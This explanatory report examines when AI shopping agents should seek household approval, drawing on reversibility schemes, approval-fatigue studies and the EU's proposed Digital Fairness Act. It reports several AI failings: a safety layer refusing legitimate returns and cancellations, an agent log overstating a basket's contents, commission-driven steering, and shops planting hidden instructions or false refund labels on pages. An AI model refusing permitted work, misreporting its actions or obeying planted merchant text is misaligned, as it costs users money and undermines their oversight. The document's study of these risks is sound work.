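The retail actions POLAR blocked most were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers use to correct a bad purchase. There is some reason to block them, because a return can itself be hard to undo. But customers should be able to return a purchase they don't want, and Kang and colleagues think refusals like this could explain why retail scores fell. The largest drop was from 0.455 to 0.213, for gpt-oss-120B.

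POLAR's better results on airline tasks may not come from its ability to tell which actions are reversible. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that recognised only exact undo actions. Their airline list contains none, so this version refused nearly every change. It still raised one model's average score by 0.087, while the full version, which searches for a way to undo each change, raised it by 0.080.

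### The same "buy" call with different remedies

Purchases are harder to label as reversible or irreversible than file deletions because the ways to undo a purchase are mostly outside the tool. Suppose an agent uses its only flight-buying tool to buy a non-refundable $180 fare in the US, ten days before departure, directly from an airline that refunds tickets cancelled within 24 hours of booking. The table changes one feature of this purchase at a time.

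| What changes | Can the household get its $180 back? |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Yes, for 24 hours |
| **Seller:** a travel site instead of the airline | Only if the site or the airline chooses to allow it |
| **Fare:** refundable instead of non-refundable | Yes, until the fare's own deadline |
| **Country:** a flight within the EU | No |
| **Date:** six days before departure instead of ten | Only if the airline chooses to allow it |

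The tool has the same label in every row. Waghmare and Sufi's conversion of the native MCP labels assigns R4 to any tool that changes an outside system, so the agent would ask even before buying the refundable fare. If somebody labelled the tool R2 because most customers have a day to cancel, an agent with an R2 budget would buy the last-minute fare without asking.

More detailed rules could help. Reversibility Classes can use the details in a call, so a rule could treat refundable fares differently if the agent had to include the fare type in the call. POLAR can make an undo path depend on a condition, such as the cancellation deadline not having passed. Neither can use a deadline that appears only in the text of the airline's terms.

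### Cancellation terms that software can check

A language model can read that paragraph, but it has to be right very often before the household can safely skip the question. Suppose the household would always notice a bad booking in time to cancel, so there is no need to ask about a $600 room that really is refundable. The agent books the wrong room 3% of the time, and the household would catch 60% of those mistakes if asked. If there is a 5% chance that the agent has misread the terms and the room is not refundable, asking saves on average:

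3% × 60% × 5% × $600 = $0.54

That is slightly more than the 50 cents it costs to ask. If the chance of misreading the terms is 1%, asking saves only 11 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking. For a $2,400 holiday let, the agent could skip the question only if it misread the terms less than about 1.2% of the time.

An agent can follow the irreversible-only rule even if merchants don't publish machine-readable terms, because it can ask whenever it is unsure. But merchants need to publish those terms for the rule to spare users many questions on expensive purchases, or for a wallet to enforce the rule without a language model.

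A useful record would need more than a box marked "refundable". It would have to include:

- the last moment to cancel, with a time zone, such as 18:00 on 9 June at the hotel
- how much the buyer gets back at each stage, and whether it comes as money or a voucher
- who pays for return postage
- any conditions, such as an unbroken seal
- the countries and kinds of buyer that the terms cover.

Some machine-readable formats for return and refund terms already exist. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web pages, has fields for the number of days a buyer has to return goods, the return fees, the country where the policy applies and seasonal exceptions. Airlines have long given travel agents coded fare rules that include refund penalties, though a household's AI agent using the airline's website may see only the prose version.

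The newer commerce protocols cover returns and refunds in less detail than an agent needs. The product feed that OpenAI introduced with Instant Checkout in 2025 had a field for the return window in days and a link to the shop's policy. An agent could use these to compare two products, but not to work out what returning one would cost. AP2's version 0.2 has no standard constraint for refunds.

A wallet company could keep one table of withdrawal rights by country and apply it to every seller, so shops shouldn't have to publish the law themselves. They would only need to supply the facts that decide whether a right applies, such as whether a sofa is made to measure.

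A dishonest shop could label a final sale as refundable to get past the agent. The MCP specification warns developers not to trust a tool's labels unless they trust whoever supplied them, and the same applies to a shop's refund labels. If the shop had signed the terms along with the basket, the household would at least have proof that it promised a refund.

When terms are missing or unclear, the agent should treat the purchase as irreversible and ask. Reversibility Classes similarly puts tools it doesn't recognise in R4. This rule would also give hotels a commercial reason to publish terms that agents can check. At three in the morning, an agent could book a room with such terms immediately, but it would have to wait for the user to wake up before booking one whose terms were left in small print.

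## Whether people catch mistakes when asked

Suppose the agent asks the household to approve a $600 hotel room for 4–6 June, but the wedding is on 12 June. If somebody taps "yes" anyway, asking has only briefly delayed the wrong booking.

All four positions assume that people usually notice mistakes when asked for approval. The irreversible-only rule saves the household's attention for purchases like flights and sofas, which helps only if someone reads those requests. Asking before every binding commitment relies on people reading many more requests. The formula for spending limits used a catch rate of 60% only as an illustration. An agent with advance authority may need just one approval, but if the household signs a mandate with the wrong date, every later check against it will pass.

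### When to check during a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when an agent should pause during a multi-step task. They first watched eight people use existing agents and look at the results only at the end, which seven of them disliked. When something was wrong, people typically read through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the work.

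Zhou and colleagues built a model of the time this takes. For each stretch of work between two checks, it comes to roughly:

time to check + chance of a mistake × (time to find it + time to redo the work)

The model works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total. (It ignores the time spent explaining a correction, because the user has to do that wherever the checks fall.)

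In the shopping task, an agent takes eight 20-second steps and gets each one right 87.5% of the time, so it completes all eight correctly only 34% of the time. The model assumes that a mistake spoils every later step. If the first step is wrong, the agent has to redo 160 seconds of work when the user checks only at the end, but only 80 seconds when the user also checks halfway through.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. When the mistake came early, the extra checks reduced the time by about 29%, but when it came late, they increased it by 4.5%.

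This is good evidence for checking a long shopping list before the basket is full, but weaker evidence about purchases, because time is the only loss in the model. A wrong item in the basket wastes a minute or so, while booking the wrong flight can't be measured that way because it costs $180. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions may need a compulsory check however accurate the agent is.

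Their model also assumes that a person who checks will recognise a mistake. Their participants had good reason to look for one, since six of the seven tasks each person saw contained an error. Even so, in the earlier eight-person study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of those involved hotel bookings, where it was less clear what counted as wrong.

### How often people say yes

Most figures on approval come from programming, where agents have asked for permission the longest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

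That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of an agent's requests if 97% of them are fine. But 62% of users have either turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for some commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 incidents. In 80 cases, the problem was automatic approval.

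There is also evidence that people approve more agent-written code as they gain experience reviewing it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The programmers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their average comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell.

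The agents may have improved, in which case more approvals would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly, so they couldn't rule this out, but they think the drop in comments points to habit.

Visa suggests that an agent might offer to stop checking after perhaps a thousand approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of growing trust. If a household taps "yes" a thousand times without reading, those approvals are no evidence that the agent bought the right things. The number of purchases the household kept would be a better guide.

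### Experiments with planted mistakes

To measure how often people catch mistakes, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

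Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with that check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a household spending its own money. An automated check may also do less well at shopping, where recognizing a mistake can depend on knowing the buyer's plans. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous without that knowledge, but a check would need to know that the wedding is on 12 June to see that a room on 4 June is a mistake.

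People did better in an experiment where half the requests were bad. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about email, documents and company purchasing. In one example, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor "report.csv", which looked harmless but contained the raw invoices.

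Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description of the action** | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| **The exact details as well** | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| **The user's original instruction and a full log as well** | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| **The same facts, arranged to explain the action's effect** | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

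Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two screens was small enough to be due to chance. A shopping agent could apply the main idea by putting "You asked for the weekend of 12 June" directly above "This room is for 4–6 June".

The fullest screen takes 17 seconds longer than the shortest, which costs about 14 cents if a person's time is worth $30 an hour. If the agent gets 3% of purchases wrong and the household can recover nothing, the fullest screen is worthwhile for purchases above about $15. The true threshold would be somewhat higher, because people also refused more good requests when they saw the fullest screen.

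The spending limit also depends on the catch rate. The limit was $28 with a 60% catch rate. It rises to $37 at the 45% that Hossain and colleagues found with the shortest screen, and to about $123 at the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. A household that rarely notices mistakes benefits little from being asked, so it should rely more on refundable fares and hard spending caps.

People also seem to be poor judges of how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

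An obvious failure helped participants catch hidden faults, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that someone who has just received the wrong shoes might check the next order carefully and then relax.

### Shopping tests without real money

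In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied tasks closer to shopping. They had 22 people do some tasks themselves and supervise OpenAI's Operator on others, on websites with manipulative designs. People almost always examined what the agent had done when it explicitly asked, for example before placing an order. They also avoided unwanted default settings 80% of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 33% when doing the task themselves.

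But supervisors focused on what the agent had selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." So an approval screen can help the household notice the wrong date, but it won't reveal a better hotel the agent never mentioned.

The screen also has to be accurate. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), one participant asked an agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed it. The researchers later designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident when they missed an error.

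No published study appears to have planted mistakes in an agent's real purchases and counted how many the buyers caught. Tang and colleagues used fictional personal details and recorded videos of Operator, so nobody could lose money. People might read more carefully when the $600 is theirs, or less carefully at home, with no researcher watching and an agent that is nearly always right.

Wallet companies could learn a lot without planting mistakes, by comparing how often people return purchases they approved in two seconds with how often they return those they studied for twenty. People may take longer over purchases they already doubt, so a randomised test of two approval screens would be better.

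### Why one more question can do harm

Long before AI agents, psychologists found that people who watch for rare events get worse at noticing them, and that repeated false alarms make people respond less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) traces the first finding to Mackworth's work on sustained monitoring and calls the second the cry-wolf effect. Security researchers later found similar inattention among computer users. In work reviewed by Hossain and colleagues, few people paid attention to the permissions an app requested on installation, and people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. The design of a warning greatly affected how people responded to it.

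Research on agents adds some evidence that the number of requests matters, including the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. If attention falls in this way, an unnecessary question takes a minute to answer and also makes people worse at answering the next one.

Suppose the household's agent asks about ten larger purchases a month, worth $4,000 in total. It gets 3% of purchases wrong, so the ten contain $120 of mistakes on average. The household catches 60% of them and saves $72.

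Now the agent also asks about 17 grocery orders of $12 each, which contain about $6 of mistakes. If each extra request lowers the catch rate by one percentage point, the result is:

| | Ten larger purchases | All 27 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| **Average mistakes in the requests** | $120 | $126 |
| **Chance of catching each mistake** | 60% | 43% |
| **Average saving** | $72 | $54 |

The household answers 17 more questions and saves $18 less, even before counting its time. An eleventh question would be worthwhile only for a purchase of about $96 or more, because it has to make up for the lost attention as well as the interruption. Without the loss of attention, the threshold would be $28.

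The fall of one point per request is an assumption, and among Anthropic's testers it was closer to a quarter of a point. At that rate, asking about all 27 purchases would save about $70, still slightly less than $72. But the testers answered their requests in one session, and a household that gets 27 requests over a month may recover between them.

Turan (2026, *Oversight Has a Capacity*) reached a similar result in a simulation with 125 coding actions. The simulated reviewer was reliable up to a set number of requests, called its capacity, and then got steadily worse. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when asking about everything. Turan assumed the shape of the decline, so the simulation shows how extra questions could do harm but does not measure whether they do.

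All this favours the irreversible-only rule over asking before every binding commitment, provided that the remaining questions are the important ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that the same condition applied in simulated approvals, which also assumed a pattern of fatigue. The rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the agent asks only about non-refundable purchases and gets 97% of them right, the household will still get used to saying yes.

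### Approval as a record and a warning

A defender of frequent confirmations could accept all of this and still argue that they have purposes besides catching mistakes. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose that an agent without explicit authority for a binding commitment should pause, state the consequences, ask for approval and keep an auditable record. Even someone who taps "yes" too quickly then knows that they have bought something, whereas Geoffrey Fowler learned about his $31 eggs from his card app.

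This is a fair point about large or unusual commitments, but a message sent promptly after the purchase would inform the household just as well. Only a confirmation can establish that a particular person agreed beforehand. That is useful to an honest shop in a dispute, but it may hurt the household. Tang and colleagues warn that without clear rules on liability, responsibility falls on the users, who are least able to manage the risk.

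Suppose a card company's insurance repays 60% of the cost of an agent's mistakes on average, but nothing if the customer approved the purchase. If the agent has a 3% error rate and buys the $180 flight without asking, mistakes cost the household $2.16 on average. If the agent asks, the household pays 50 cents for the interruption and the full price of any mistake it approves. Asking is better only if the household catches more than about 69% of mistakes, which is higher than most of the rates in these experiments.

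### Delays, summaries and batches

Another way to involve a person is for the agent to announce a purchase, wait two hours and then order unless somebody objects. This is the European Law Institute's idea of treating silence as consent, but with a longer wait. Unlike a refund, the wait helps even with purchases that nobody can undo, because people can object before the agent buys anything.

If the household sees the announcement in time half the time, and catches 60% of mistakes when it does, the delay stops 30% of them. That is reasonable for a $40 ink cartridge but too little for a $2,400 sofa, where the agent should wait for an answer. The delay also doesn't suit a fare that will be gone by morning. A five-minute delay could help with messages to the car's seller, in case one reveals the household's price limit.

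A daily summary interrupts the household only once a day, but it comes after the purchases, so it helps only with those the household can still cancel. If the summary arrives at eight every morning and the agent buys a US flight at five past eight, the household will hear about it with five minutes of the 24-hour cancellation period left. The agent should report purchases with short cancellation deadlines immediately and leave the rest for the summary. The summary should also use the shops' receipts instead of the agent's account.

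The third possibility is to ask users to approve several actions together. Some agents already ask users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they have thought of something better.

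For the wedding, a single screen could show the flight out on 11 June, the flight back on 13 June and the hotel room on 4–6 June. Each booking might look fine by itself, but the hotel's wrong dates are easier to spot next to the flight dates. Showing purchases together works best when they are few and related. In a list of 30 unrelated groceries, a wrong item is easy to miss, and the household may approve the whole list because most of it is right.

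## Who should choose the trigger

A household that rarely reads approval requests may be better off with a $200 limit than with a question about every order. But the household need not choose the trigger itself. The agent's developer could fix it in the software, a card network could impose one on every agent that uses its cards, or a legislature could write one into law.

The household has the strongest claim to choose the trigger because the money is its own. Only the household knows that it needs $200 for this month's electricity bill, or that a wedding might be rescheduled. But it usually doesn't know how often its agent makes mistakes, and it may overestimate how carefully it will read the agent's approval requests.

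For now, developers mostly set the trigger. They can measure the error rate across thousands of users, but they also have commercial reasons to make the agent ask less often. An agent that asks fewer questions looks more capable, and if shops pay the developer for sales, each question risks losing one.

A card network can enforce a rule without relying on the agent, but it handles only payments, so it can't stop an agent from agreeing by message to buy a car. Visa's 2026 rules require the agent's provider to enforce controls that match the user's instructions, so the user chooses the trigger within the settings the provider offers.

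A law can require agents to ask even when their developers would prefer otherwise, and it can protect hotels from speculative bookings that a household would approve. But the same law has to suit a student and a millionaire, and legislators can't revise it every time agents improve.

### What the European Commission has proposed

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would give most of the choice to consumers. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add rules for digital markets.

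Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as entering into contracts, without human intervention. William Fry notes that the definition covers AI systems under human oversight and any software that can reorder household supplies unprompted. The law firm Bristows thinks it may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

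Article 26 applies to businesses that offer such systems to consumers. When a consumer first uses the agent, the provider must have them choose between three settings:

- The consumer confirms every contract.
- The consumer confirms only certain contracts, using criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
- The consumer confirms none, and the agent makes contracts alone.

(The summary in Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes one option as accepting the contracts "selected", which probably means the third.)

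The provider must give the consumer a lasting record of the choice, and the consumer can change it at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent must show key information, including the price and the seller's identity. In a negotiation, the first setting would presumably cover offers as well as acceptances.

Article 27 covers contracts in which both sides use automated systems. The seller could supply the legally required information in machine-readable form and would not need the "order with obligation to pay" button. The consumer would receive a readable confirmation afterwards.

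This would remove much of the doubt about whether an agent can press that button, at least when it deals with a seller's agent. It would also remove a checkpoint, because if the household had chosen not to require confirmation, its last deliberate decision might be a setting it picked months before the agent ordered a $2,400 sofa. The household would keep its other rights, because the recitals state that using an agent does not waive them.

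None of this is law yet. On 30 November 2026, the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reported that only the Commission's proposal existed and the European Parliament and the Council could still amend it. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) considers short for the amount of redesign required. Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), written before the proposal appeared, did not expect the act to be in force before the end of 2028.

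If the proposal passes unchanged, any breach of Article 26 will automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### Irreversibility is not one of the options

The three settings correspond to three of the four positions on when to ask. Confirming every contract means asking before every binding commitment, a maximum price is a monetary threshold, and confirming nothing means authorising the agent in advance. No setting corresponds to the fourth position, which is to ask only before irreversible actions.

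A consumer might still be able to make reversibility a criterion, for example by telling the agent to ask unless the purchase can be cancelled for a full refund for at least 48 hours. But the criteria lawyers mention are a maximum price and a time limit. If the settings screen has only a box for the price, the consumer can't enter a refund condition. Refund terms are also harder for a provider's software to check than prices.

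Some consumers would probably want to choose the trigger themselves. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a report by four UK regulators, which found that people worry far more about an unauthorised payment they can't undo than about a bad café recommendation. A provider could let consumers set two price limits, a low one for final sales and a higher one for purchases with a clear right to a refund.

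All three settings also concern contracts, so none of them covers disclosures such as the household's top price for the car.

### A reason to ask even about a refundable room

The proposal makes one exception to the consumer's choice. Under Article 26(4)(b), if the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose no confirmation. William Fry reports that the recitals give sponsored suggestions and preference for a merchant's own products as examples.

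This reason for asking is different from the earlier ones. Suppose two hotels are equally good for the wedding, and both offer free cancellation. One charges $560 and pays the agent's provider nothing. The other charges $600 and pays the provider $60. If the agent books the second, the household pays $40 more.

The household could cancel, but it sees no reason to because the dates are right and the room is pleasant. Free cancellation corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices, and nobody in the household has seen the $560 room. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would make this booking without asking. If 10,000 households booked the same way, together they would overpay by $400,000 and the provider would collect $600,000.

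Whether asking helps depends on what the screen shows. A notice like "we earn a commission from this hotel" gives the household little to act on. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A better screen would show the $560 room beside the $600 one.

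The exception would also affect how providers make money. As William Fry points out, an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask about each conflicted contract. If a household spends $12,000 a year through its agent and shops pay a 2% commission, the provider earns $240 a year. To give up commissions and spare the household the questions, the provider would need to charge about $20 a month.

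If it kept the commissions and nearly every shop paid them, the household would get a question about nearly every purchase, including the milk, and might then approve the $600 room without reading the disclosure.

### Commissions after a sale and shops' own agents

Lawyers have already found cases that the exception does not clearly settle. According to CIOtrends, the law firm Bristows asks whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment "for proposing" a contract. Such commissions are ordinary; OpenAI charged merchants a fee on completed purchases when it launched Instant Checkout in 2025.

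A fee that depends on a sale gives a provider at least as much reason to steer the buyer as a fee for the proposal does. Such a fee may be a conflict of interest even if, as a provider could argue, it pays for the sale and not for the proposal. If the final text exempted such fees, providers could avoid the rule by changing when merchants pay them.

A retailer's own agent is a harder case. A supermarket has an interest in selling its own groceries, and William Fry thinks the recital on preferred products could cover that interest. If it does, the supermarket's agent could never reorder milk without asking, even for a customer who had chosen not to be asked.

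This seems excessive when the customer named both the shop and the brand, because the agent can't steer the choice. It makes more sense when the customer asked for "milk" and the agent chose the supermarket's most profitable carton. An exemption for products the consumer has specified would separate the two cases fairly well.

Busch had warned in July 2026 that a merchant's agent may favour the merchant's products in ways the consumer can't see. He called for rules that distinguish between independent agents, agents inside a marketplace and agents built into an operating system. He also wanted the rules to be proportionate to the risk, since an agent that has the consumer confirm every decision differs from one that transacts alone. The proposal's three settings partly follow this advice, but the conflict rule, as lawyers describe it, does not distinguish between these types of agent.

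It is also unclear how the consumer's choice fits with payment law. A household that chose not to be asked for confirmation might still have to authenticate a €200 payment with its bank. According to William Fry, the ban on manipulative design covers interfaces that deceive consumers but does not mention merchants that manipulate the agent, for example with hidden instructions on a product page.

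*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves for later analysis how well the proposal would protect people who use AI agents.

### Free choice or a protective default

Article 26 makes consumers choose a setting, while a protective default would start everyone on a cautious setting and let them change it. The same proposal uses a protective default for games aimed at minors, which would have to keep paid virtual currencies switched off until a parent approves them, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

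In a 2009 study of retirement saving, Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reported that making new employees decide whether to join their company's plan raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points, compared with letting them ignore the form. In their model, a forced choice works better when people procrastinate and differ in what they want, while a default works better when people don't understand the decision well.

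Although households want different things from an agent, someone new to one doesn't know how often it is wrong and probably wants to get past the settings screen. Many first-time users may accept less protection, as most Claude Code users have.

The cost of a poorly chosen trigger depends mainly on whether people read what they approve. Suppose an agent places 208 grocery orders of $12 and makes 30 larger purchases of $400 in a year. It gets 3% of all these purchases wrong, each question costs 50 cents, and the household can't recover any money lost to mistakes. The table shows the combined cost of the questions and the uncaught mistakes.

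| Setting | Questions a year | Yearly cost if the household catches 60% of mistakes | Yearly cost if it catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirm every purchase** | 238 | $293 | $495 |
| **Confirm purchases above $28** | 30 | $234 | $401 |
| **Confirm nothing** | 0 | $435 | $435 |

If the household catches 60% of mistakes, confirming everything by default costs $59 more than using the limit, while confirming nothing costs $201 more. If it catches 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's test with coding agents, confirming everything costs the most of the three. Confirming everything costs less than confirming nothing only if the household catches more than about 27% of mistakes.

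The limit does best in both columns, which is a reason to start people with one. The household can't easily work out the amount, but the developer can suggest it from its own error data. The household would still have to accept or change the figure, so this would be compatible with an active choice.

The developer could also delay the choice until the household has some experience with the agent. The agent could ask before each of the first ten purchases, then show how many the household kept and offer the three settings. Article 26 as proposed requires the choice at first use, so the household would have to start by choosing to confirm everything. According to CIOtrends, the article's criteria could include how long a choice lasts. A setting that expired after three months would give the household a reason to reconsider its choice.

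Busch would put more of this into the technical protocols that agents use, so that software enforces consent. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* describes his earlier proposals, which included standard interfaces with built-in confirmation for purchases, cancellations and withdrawals. He accepts that regulators who act early could misjudge a changing technology, but thinks waiting is now riskier, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had become hard to challenge.

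Developers may have their own reason to start cautiously. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. If an agent made mistakes on 3% of purchases, about 26% of users would see one in their first ten purchases. If people then acted as they said they would, the developer would lose about 16% of its users. If the agent asked first and users caught 60% of its mistakes, the developer would lose about 7%.
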